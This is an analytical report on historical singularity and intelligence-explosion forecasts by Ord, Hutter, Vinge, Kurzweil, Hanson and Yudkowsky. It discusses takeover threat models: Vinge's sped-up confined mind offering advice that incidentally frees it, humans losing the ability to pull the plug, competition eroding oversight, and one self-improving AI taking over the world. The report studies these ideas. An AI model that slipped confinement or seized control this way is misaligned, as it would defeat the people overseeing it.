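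### A floor of three months

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can push generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes the system capable, so the gains would probably run out soon unless the model itself improved.

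Suppose that no doubling in the four-year series can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, so after 3.75 years the machines are sixteen times as fast as at the start. The fifth doubling would have taken a month and a half, but now it takes three months, as does every later one. Speed then doubles four times a year, a factor of sixteen annually, and there is no singularity.

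At year four, where the original sum reaches infinity, the machines are 32 times as fast as at the start. At year ten they are more than 500 million times as fast, compared with 32 times at the human pace of one doubling every two years. The result depends heavily on the floor. With a floor of one year, the machines are 512 times as fast at year ten. These numbers assume that every loop still doubles speed, which would eventually stop being true as well.

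In broad outline, Ord expects growth to start at the human pace, speed up as machines take over more of the research, settle into a much faster exponential when generation times can shrink no further, and finally slow as ability nears a ceiling. He does not think the absence of a singularity makes this path safe, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

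Because so much depends on generation times, he suggests requiring leading AI companies to report them. Growth rates alone can mislead. If a measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially. Even if that pattern continued, the measure would never reach infinity, because its monthly growth rate would always be finite. And no one can confirm or rule out a singularity from measurements over a limited range without assuming how the loop behaves outside it.

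Another difficulty is that improvements may arrive at random times. Li and colleagues model this with an arrival rate that rises with ability. Applied to the four-year sum, their model gives an average of four years until the infinity, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 years. After the first doubling, the average time left is two years, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. The uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the time left, so forecasters would not become relatively more certain as the date approached.

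### More speed and more intelligence

The machine scientists become more numerous in Solomonoff's model and faster in Ord's simplified version, but neither model requires them to become cleverer. Ord says that the recent efficiency models describe a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter had already separated speed from intelligence in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). A mind running on a faster computer reaches the same conclusions sooner, while a more intelligent mind reaches conclusions that the original would have missed.

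Hutter also asked what an explosion of speed would look like to those inside it. If minds live in a simulated world that speeds up along with them, they don't notice the acceleration, but they see the outside world slow down.

In the four-year sum, the first doubling takes the machine researchers two years at human speed. The second takes one calendar year at double speed, which is again two years of work for them, and every later doubling also takes them two years. In their time, Moore's law continues unchanged and the singularity never comes. With the three-month floor, they would even see progress slow down. At sixteen times human speed, a three-month wait for the next chips lasts four years for them, and the wait after that lasts eight.

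Hutter expected unaccelerated humans, watching from outside, to see something very different. Their role would diminish, and events would soon move too fast for them to follow. The accelerated minds could slow down to talk to them, but a biological brain can absorb only so much, so he thought intelligent interaction would become impossible after a brief period. He doubted that these humans would still associate what was happening with intelligence.

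That describes people becoming irrelevant through speed alone. But this prediction doesn't follow from any of the growth equations, because a fast mind can still wait for instructions, as a computer does between keystrokes.

The meaning of a singularity also depends on what A measures. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system is perfectly reliable. That would be useful, but it would not end the human era. He makes the same point about the time horizon from the research organisation METR, which measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take humans. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

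### The clock and the people

Each of these calculations starts once machines can do research, so it gives the lag after that point but not the date when machines reach it. Solomonoff based his arrival date on a guess about when someone would find a general theory of problem solving, and a fifty-year error in that guess would not change his equations. His figures imply roughly two decades from Milestone E to Milestone G. The four-year sum is shorter partly because it starts with machines already doing all the research.

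None of the equations has a term for human relevance, though Moravec's comes close for research. In his equation knowledge grows at a rate of 1 + V, where the 1 is the human contribution, so the human share of progress is 1/(1 + V). If doublings originally took two years, that share is 90% about six and a half years before the singularity, 50% two years before and 1% about ten days before. At 1%, research would hardly slow if every human researcher stopped work, but only because Moravec adds the human and machine contributions together. If machines still needed people for some step, such as approving experiments, research would stop without them even at that share.

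Solomonoff's equations do not include production or power. He expected people to decide which inventions to use while the machine community grew a hundredfold, but the equations would give the same dates if the machines decided.

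## Vernor Vinge, 1993: the end of the human era

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. His abstract continues, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." That prediction is closer to the central claim than anything in Good or Solomonoff. Moravec named his equations after Vinge, but Vinge's own argument contains no equations and doesn't require anything to become infinite.

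### Where the word came from

Ulam (1958) described his famous conversation with von Neumann in one sentence of the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. The sentence follows von Neumann's remark that people might lose their present curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things. Ulam describes the singularity as a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". He doesn't specify which of them put it that way, and the passage doesn't mention machines cleverer than people.

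Vinge recalled in a 2001 interview, excerpted in the science-fiction dictionary entry *Singularity*, that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In a short piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He compared this transition to the centre of a black hole, because nobody could see what lay beyond it. This was already a problem for novelists. He wrote that an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

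In 1993 Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann was talking about normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. In a 2008 interview that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he added that without superhuman intelligence, progress would probably never become too fast for people to understand.

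Vinge read von Neumann as describing people overwhelmed by progress that they are still making themselves, whereas in Vinge's own version, as he put it in 2001, "the creative impetus would not be from us".

### Four routes, two of them through people

Vinge described four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up".
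- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

The last two routes produce enhanced people. Vinge called the network and interface routes "intelligence amplification" and thought them much easier than building an AI, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He guessed that a PhD with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He had hoped this approach would also be safer but came to doubt it. Enhanced individuals might form a "rather sinister elite", with instincts left over from millions of years of deadly competition.

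These routes make Vinge's claim broader than the central claim, which starts from human-level AI. If enhanced people came first, everyone else could become irrelevant before any machine reached human level. Whether the human era would then be over depends on whether enhanced people still count as human. Even in Vinge's best case, people who stay as they are could expect only kind treatment, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves" but no actual control.

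Vinge had "little doubt" that people taking the AI route could build a machine more intelligent than a human shortly after building one that was equal. Good had supported this step with a guess about cost. Vinge gives no direct argument for it, but his distinction between two kinds of superhumanity provides part of one.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

A weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind running faster. Vinge imagines a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Within a few of those years, Vinge argues, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. He was responding to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them.

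Strong superhumanity is a difference in the quality of thought. Hutter later drew a similar distinction between intelligence and speed. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but the strong kind was a better guide to what would follow the singularity.

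The gap between human-level AI and weak superhumanity looks short, because an owner could cross it by buying faster hardware, unless the first human-level system already needed the fastest available. Weak superhumanity is enough for Vinge's argument against confinement, and for cheap copies to displace people.

### Unemployment and competition

Vinge expected to see signs that the singularity was approaching. Machines would take over increasingly high-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a steadily smaller elite and fulfilling old predictions of "true technological unemployment." Ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing, a radical idea took decades to become familiar. By 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

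If Vinge was right about jobs, people would start to lose economic relevance before superhuman intelligence existed. But mass unemployment would not show that the human era had ended, because the remaining elite could still be doing the research and making the decisions.

Vinge thought that if the singularity could happen, it would. He argued that even if every government understood and feared the danger, each advance in automation would bring such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it would merely let someone else get it first. This is a good reason to doubt that one country could stop the process alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that a treaty could work if its members could check on one another, a possibility Vinge doesn't consider.

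Competition gives stronger support to the claim that people would lose control. Vinge considered building rules into a machine's mind, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able, so competitors would favour the more dangerous versions. Competition could also weaken human oversight. If companies that let machines decide did better than companies whose managers kept overruling them, managers would lose control of decisions even if no machine tried to take it.

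### The arrival window

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Participants at a workshop in August 1992 disagreed widely about how far hardware still had to go. A minority thought the largest computers had at least a thousandth of the human brain's computing power. Another minority thought single neurons might do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case computers could be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. If computing power doubled every two years, closing a thousandfold gap would take about 20 years, and closing a ten-billionfold gap would take about 66.

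Most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window is almost the same, even though he thought the software would be difficult enough to delay intelligent machines until hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. That delay should have extended his window well past 2032, unless he thought the later hardware dates unlikely.

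The novelist Bruce Sterling objected in a 2004 talk, summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2004), that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. But the period Vinge forecast had not yet begun. It runs to the end of 2030, so it is still too early to call the forecast wrong. If the Singularity came later, that would count against his dates but not against his claim that it would end the human era.

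### How fast

Vinge wrote that the singularity would "probably occur faster than any technical revolution seen so far". He spoke of the post-human era beginning within a month or two of the triggering event, or even within a day or two.

Vinge argues by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because they have to try things out in the world. People can simulate the results in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals.

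This supports a large increase in speed, but not a transition lasting days. Simulation saves time only where the simulator already knows enough to get the right answer. Otherwise, even a very fast mind has to wait for an experiment. In Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had since become far faster without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney replied that there might still be too little computing power in the world to make a difference. Neither point settles the question, because nobody had yet observed machines doing most of the research.

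The human era could end much more slowly than Vinge predicted. If people lost their relevance over twenty years, the era would still end, but they would have time to argue about it and perhaps to prepare.

### Foreseeing defeat without foreseeing the moves

Vinge weakened his claim that nobody can predict what follows when others questioned it. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did. In reply, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He later complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that superhumans would bring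 big changes, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about date and speed were not part of the concept. By then the definition also no longer included the end of the human era.

Vinge was still comparing people to animals in 2007, when he wrote that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm. Finney had already answered this kind of comparison in the 1998 discussion. He pointed out that insects have no idea what human society is, yet butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom would try to catch them. Simple creatures can therefore predict the few things about complex ones that matter most to them.

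A weak chess player can't foresee a grandmaster's moves but can foresee losing. Under chess's Elo rating system, someone rated 400 points below an opponent should expect to score about 9% of the available points, and someone rated 800 points below about 1%. The result becomes easier to predict as the gap grows, even though the moves become harder to predict. Similarly, someone could expect people to lose control to much more capable machines without knowing how it would happen or what the machines would do next.

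The comparison is limited because a chess opponent wants to win, whereas a superhuman machine might aim to keep people in charge, or might have no aims at all. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, but rabbits did not design humans or choose what humans would want. The prediction that people would contribute little to research is therefore better supported than the prediction that they would lose control. The first depends mainly on what the machines can do and what they cost, while the second also requires an assumption about the machines' aims, or about competition pushing people to hand over decisions.

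According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), Vinge thought machines would be wise enough to keep people around as a backup, because human minds can work without massive connectivity. People would then survive but no longer be relevant. He answered "About four hours" when asked how long there would be between machines becoming smart enough to exterminate people and wise enough not to.

### What would show that no singularity was coming

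Vinge took seriously the possibility that he was wrong. If brains were far more powerful than most people thought, or if machines could not think at all, he expected hardware improvements to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up", and progress would end. People would probably see this period as a golden age.

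Vinge annotated the paper in 2003, and *Technological Singularity* includes his comments. He now thought he had missed the strongest argument against a singularity, that people might never learn to organise powerful hardware into a superhuman mind. He expressed it as a half-joking law that the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. If that were true, raising hardware performance from a million units to a trillion would only double what software could do. He suggested watching progress with large software projects and progress in applying ideas from biology to massively parallel systems.

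In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described a scenario without a singularity, which he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". Ever larger software projects would fail, until no amount of money could disguise it. Demand for better hardware would fall because nobody could use it properly, so manufacturers would slow down even without reaching a physical limit. Research on new materials would then stagnate for lack of better computers. Vinge imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around care homes and asking where the singularity was.

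Large neural networks belong to the second trend Vinge wanted people to watch. Their recent gains on work tasks, such as those Mertens and colleagues measured, are so far evidence against an Age of Failed Dreams.

### Later revisions

In the 1998 discussion, Vinge bet that the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff through networks of many small devices. The second most likely, in his view, was that no singularity would occur, because people might fail to manage the complexity of software.

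His 2003 comments kept the window of 2005 to 2030 but left the speed more open. The transition to superhuman control could take a few hundred hours in a hard takeoff, or decades and perhaps more than a century in a soft one. Vinge measured takeoff up to the point of superhuman control, so his takeoff is closer than Bostrom's to the lag in the central claim. He would still have counted a soft takeoff of more than a century as a singularity, but the loss of relevance would be too slow to fit the central claim.

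In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge told computing specialists not to trust any single grand projection, and he described three alternatives to the singularity. A catastrophe could destroy the world's computers, progress could level off and leave programmers maintaining old software forever, or governments could use computers to enforce the law everywhere. He considered the singularity "the most likely of the non-disasters", which leaves open whether he thought some disaster was more likely.

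In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing". He now described a soft takeoff as taking years, and said people might not agree on when it had begun or ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, perhaps at the climax of an arms race. He found it difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff and hoped that enhancing people would let researchers keep up with events. He thought this might not slow the transition but could give people some control over it.

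## Ray Kurzweil: a date read off a smooth curve

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose companies made early software for reading print and recognising speech, has kept to two exact years. In 1999 he predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he set the Singularity for 2045. Vinge, by contrast, gave a window of 25 years and later said the transition might take decades. Kurzweil takes his dates from charts of how fast technology has improved, and he is the main figure in what Yudkowsky called the school of accelerating change.

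### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that biological evolution and technology both speed up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. For example, engineers use existing computers to design the next generation. As computers become more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving them, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises.

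Kurzweil's most important chart plots how many calculations per second a thousand dollars bought, at constant prices, for 49 well-known calculators and computers, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. The points curve upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would make a straight line. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2000. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, the last of the five technologies on the chart, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors.

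Kurzweil drew similar charts for computer memory, DNA sequencing, the number of internet hosts and the shrinking size of components. He also estimated that the overall rate of progress, which he measured by how often fundamentally new methods appear, doubles every decade. On that basis, the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

His simplified model starts with ordinary exponential growth, as in Moravec's case V = W. Adding exponentially growing expenditure on computers turns it into a double exponential. The curve that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century data is

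calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

Kurzweil then extended the curve into the future. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. His formula reaches that figure in 2023 and ten billion times as much in 2049. It never reaches infinity, and Kurzweil wrote that growth would only seem to break from the past because unenhanced people could no longer follow it.

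### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

In *A singularity q + a* (2005), a set of questions and answers about the book, Kurzweil lowered his estimate for the brain to 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2020. Hardware alone would not be enough, but he expected scientists to find the software by studying the brain, since the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen brain regions. He expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and human-level AI by the end of that decade.

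*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (AI Impacts, 2015) reconstructs the argument for the later date. Kurzweil estimated the capacity of all living human brains at 10^26 calculations per second. He expected manufacturers to produce at least that much computing power every year in the early 2030s, but he did not think this profound enough to call a singularity. He set the threshold at the point when each year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He expected this by the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second and a trillion dollars of annual spending would buy a billion times as much.

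AI Impacts could not see why machines a billion times as powerful as all living people combined should transform the world if machines equal to all of them would not. It also found that Kurzweil called progress in brain science exponential without working out how many years the necessary progress would take, so he had no real argument that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

The sixteen years between 2029 and 2045 therefore depend on a threshold that Kurzweil chose rather freely, and on extending the curve past 2029 unchanged. He expected machines to redesign themselves in ever faster cycles, but his calculation has no term for these cycles. If machines joined the research community, as they do in Solomonoff's equations, the curve should steepen, and the lag could be much shorter.

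### A doubling time one third longer

Kurzweil argued that even large errors would hardly change his dates. If each neuron did a thousand times as much computing as he assumed, machines would match the brain only about nine years later, and a millionfold error would delay them by 17 years. He was right about errors in how much computing is needed to match the brain, but an error in the doubling time matters more because it adds a delay at every doubling.

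Kurzweil's 2005 figures require the doubling time for computing power per dollar to keep falling. If computing power per dollar doubled every year and $1,000 was going to buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2020, then $1,000 bought about 3 × 10^11 in 2005, 15 doublings earlier. Reaching 10^26 by 2045 takes about 48 doublings from the 2005 level, or one every ten months on average.

| Doubling time from 2005 | $1,000 buys 10^16 | $1,000 buys 10^26 |
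|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's: about a year, then falling | 2020 | 2045 |
| Kurzweil's, with every doubling a third longer | 2025 | 2058 |
| 12 months throughout | 2020 | 2053 |
| 16 months throughout | 2025 | 2069 |

Making every doubling a third longer delays the Singularity by 13 years. If the doubling time also stops falling, the delay is 24 years.

Kurzweil himself seems to have moved towards the last row. expanding.mind's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, an outline of his 2024 book of the same name, gives a doubling time of about 16 months. In a Science Friday interview about the book, he described 81 years of data as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means a fixed doubling time, whereas in 2001 he had emphasised that the line was not straight.

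Kurzweil still predicts the Singularity for 2045, but with a smaller increase in intelligence. In 2005 he said it meant a billionfold increase. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports a 2025 lecture in which he spoke of a millionfold increase. If both figures measure the same thing, the smaller one needs ten fewer doublings, which moves the date in the last row from 2069 to 2056. Even so, his 2005 calculation no longer gives 2045 with his newer doubling time.

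### Merging with machines

Kurzweil expects people to become part of the machines that overtake them. He predicts that from about 2030, robots the size of blood cells, called nanobots, will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect neurons to computers. The artificial part of a person's mind would then keep growing while the biological part stayed the same, so he expects the artificial part to predominate in the 2030s. He thinks this will happen through "a great many small steps", each of which people will accept because it is useful.

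People who refused enhancement would fare much as they do in Vinge's best case. Kurzweil thought superhuman minds would seem like "transcendent servants" to these people but would spend only a trivial part of their powers looking after them. He also wrote that people would lose control of progress, and that their ability to pull the plug would prove an illusion. So he affirms the central claim for unenhanced people, with a lag of no more than sixteen years.

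Kurzweil denies that humanity loses relevance, because he counts enhanced people as human. He even counts minds with no biological part, because they come from human civilisation. This definition makes his denial too easy, since no machine built by people could then make humanity irrelevant, whatever it did to them.

Kurzweil has also used a much narrower definition of "human". *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) sets out the rules of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor about whether a computer would pass for human by 2029. The rules define a human as a biological person whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine. Under that definition, he fully accepts the central claim.

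The harder case is a person whose brain is connected to a far more powerful computer. On Kurzweil's figures for 2045, all biological brains together would have about a billionth the capacity of that year's new machines. Human decisions could still matter if the person's wishes directed the whole system. But if the artificial part formed its own aims and the biological part went along with them, the person would have become irrelevant without noticing. We can't tell from computing power per dollar which of these would happen.

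Merging also has to come soon enough. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 and safe brain implants take until 2060, machines could displace people for three decades before people can safely merge with them. Kurzweil's nanobot forecast is separate from his computing forecast and has much weaker support.

### Objections to the curve

Many of Kurzweil's critics reject his dates but not his central claim. After reading the 2005 book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that superintelligent AI might exist in a century but was less likely than enthusiasts thought. That view is compatible with a very short lag.

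One common objection is that Kurzweil's milestones only seem to speed up because of how people choose them. In his account, the first steps of life took billions of years, new animal body plans took tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands and the World Wide Web took a few years. But people remember recent events in more detail. Someone making such a list in 1900 would probably have included the telegraph, the telephone and the electric light, and found history accelerating towards 1900. Kurzweil replied in the 2005 book by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, which showed the same acceleration. This shows that he didn't pick events to suit himself, but everyone who made those lists also lived recently, so the lists could share the same bias. His two dates depend mainly on the computing chart, where the objection is weaker because anyone can check a machine's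 speed and price.

The economist John Quiggin objected that computing's rapid progress is unusual. In his review of the 2005 book, republished in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), he noted that the book had taken six weeks to reach him by post, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship, and that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, often travelling more slowly. Kurzweil answered that everything of value would eventually become information technology, and that in the 2020s table-top machines would make almost any product from cheap raw materials. More than half the decade has passed without such machines, so Quiggin's objection still holds for production, though it matters less for research that people can do entirely on computers.

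Exponential growth also runs out. Quiggin noted in 2005 that on existing trends transistors would be smaller than atoms within 15 years, and that the industry had plans for only about another hundredfold gain. Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then leveling off, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. He replied that an approaching limit pushes engineers to find a successor, as they had four times already, and that three-dimensional circuits would come next. He thought the ultimate limits were remote because physics would allow a two-pound computer to perform 10^42 calculations per second.

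Four successful changes of technology are fair evidence that a fifth will come, but weaker evidence that it will come on time. If engineers needed ten extra years to find a successor, the Singularity would come ten years late. Solomonoff had called his own trust in such successors a kind of faith. Kurzweil shows less doubt, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) criticises him for treating the law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. His best evidence is that growth in computing continued smoothly through two world wars and the Depression.

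In *Appendix L*, Bess argues that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally, but this argument relies on rounded figures. Kurzweil said that people would make twenty years' worth of progress in the fourteen years after 2000, and the same amount again in the next seven. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and they shrink too slowly to have a finite total. Growth on that scale may still be impossible, but Kurzweil's law does not imply infinite progress in 2028.

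### Paul Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, disputed Kurzweil's step from hardware to software. In *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) accepted that a singularity might occur one day, but argued that Kurzweil's timetable required scientists' understanding of every part of the brain to accelerate massively. They expected a "complexity brake" instead. In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the brain was becoming harder to understand as scientists learned more, because closer study kept revealing more variation among neurons.

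In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book. He had given a more useful answer in 2001, when he argued that the human genome contains about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, so the brain's initial design should fit into about a hundred million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. He also argued that most of the brain's complexity comes from repeated patterns and learning, and that engineers would not have to copy every detail.

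This limits how much design there is to discover, but a short design can still be hard to understand. The genome is also a set of instructions for growing a brain, and someone who could read every instruction might still not know how the finished brain recognises a face.

Allen has been closer to the truth on neuroscience. In the mid-2020s, scientists still do not have working models of the whole human brain. But his objection is now a weaker argument against the 2029 date than it seemed in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that the software could come from understanding the brain, duplicating it or building an equivalent from scratch. Developers of large language models have progressed mainly by the last route. Kurzweil had described something similar in 2001, when he predicted that computers would learn to read by the 2010s and that people could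 then have them read all the world's literature.

### The Turing-test bet and the dates since 2024

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In the Science Friday interview he said AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, but he saw no reason to change the prediction. On a 2026 podcast, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he repeated 2029 and said people would not be convinced in 2026. His expectations for merging have also changed little. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report, says he expects digital copies of particular people by the end of this decade, followed by brain implants and nanobots in the 2030s.

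The bet with Kapor runs until the end of 2029, and its test is much harder than fooling a casual user for five minutes. Three judges each interview four candidates, the computer and three people, by text for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

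Forecasters think Kurzweil will probably win his bet. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) stood at 85% in October 2025. A few months earlier, traders in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him a 60% chance. That market pays out only if the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, announces that he has won, so the price may partly reflect doubt about the procedure.

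Kurzweil could win the bet and still be wrong about what he now predicts for 2029. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of the podcast, he says that an AI that passes the Turing test only matches an ordinary person, and that human-level AI needs expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine them. This standard is much higher than the bet's and closer to this report's definition of human-level AI.

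In 1999 his date looked extreme, but by 2026 he could present it as more cautious than Elon Musk's forecast of that same year. It is still well before 2047, the date AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey. Kurzweil's dates have not moved, so they don't fit Quiggin's October 2026 comparison of superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always twenty years away. His date for human-level AI was thirty years away when he first gave it and is now three years away, so the forecast can soon be tested.

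## Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky: one project or the whole economy

Kurzweil took his dates from the price of computing. Hanson, an economist, looked at the growth of the whole world economy. Yudkowsky thought no such trend would continue once machines could redesign themselves. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is a nickname for very fast self-improvement.

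Both men expected machines to displace people soon after matching them. Yudkowsky expected what he called a local takeoff, in which one project's AI would rewrite itself and surpass the rest of the world within days to months. Hanson expected a global one, in which large numbers of cheap machines would speed up the whole economy over several years.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another. It sells almost nothing and uses each improvement to make the next. When its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, it suddenly expands and "takes over the world". Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

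The nearest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals their first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson concluded that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs would be an exception.

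Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's team differed from the case he had in mind in how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work, and in how much early success helps later success. Engelbart's tools contributed to further work slowly, through people whose brains stayed the same. Yudkowsky thought these two factors explained why human brains did take over the planet.

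Yudkowsky's reply explains Engelbart's failure quite well, but it gives less support to the claim that one AI project would leave the others behind. Chimpanzees couldn't copy human language or read human plans, whereas AI developers can hire one another's staff and study one another's products.

### An optimizer with no fixed part

In a June 2008 post, Yudkowsky described intelligence as the power to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Jumbling the parts of a car at random would almost never make a vehicle, but engineers build one reliably, and natural selection reliably produces animals that can reproduce. He called both engineering and natural selection optimization processes.

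He then distinguished such a process from what it makes. Natural selection made cats, which are immensely complicated, but selection itself is little more than mutation, recombination and reproduction. Genes hardly ever improve the way selection works. The few exceptions, such as cells, DNA and sex, were so powerful that biologists divide the history of life by them. Similarly, each scientific discovery makes others possible, but scientists make them all with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. Writing and the scientific method changed how people use their brains, but those changes were shallow compared with the brain's own design.

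An AI that understood its own source code could change the part that does the improving. Yudkowsky therefore rejected forecasts that extend a graph of output over time. He wanted to graph how much product a given amount of optimization yields. A self-improving AI's product adds to its optimization, so the same relationship between input and output that would give steady growth from constant input could give an explosion.

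This applies only above some level of ability. Yudkowsky compared a weak AI editing its own code to a chimpanzee asked to rewrite its own brain. He admitted that these analogies were good for qualitative predictions at best.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky made the disagreement more precise. He called the return on reinvested thinking k, the letter nuclear engineers use for the number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. He set out three positions.

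| Return | Argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1, a "fizzle" | Each further gain costs far more thought than the last | AI never replaces most skilled labour, and life goes on much as before |
| k slightly above 1, "combustion" | The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows exponentially, and one AI adds little to it | Growth speeds up gradually, to a doubling time of between a month and a year |
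| k well above 1 on short timescales, an "explosion" | An AI can enlarge and speed up its own mind, which people never could | One system pulls far ahead of everyone |

He attributed the middle position roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed that it was fair.

Self-improvement fizzles if results grow only with the logarithm of effort. Suppose an AI puts a million units of work into improving itself and gains six units, the base-ten logarithm of a million. With 1,000,006 units to invest, it would gain about 6.000003, and further rounds would add practically nothing.

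Timescale matters as much as the size of the return. In the first man-made self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because the reaction depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that were released late, as fission products decayed. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a k of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

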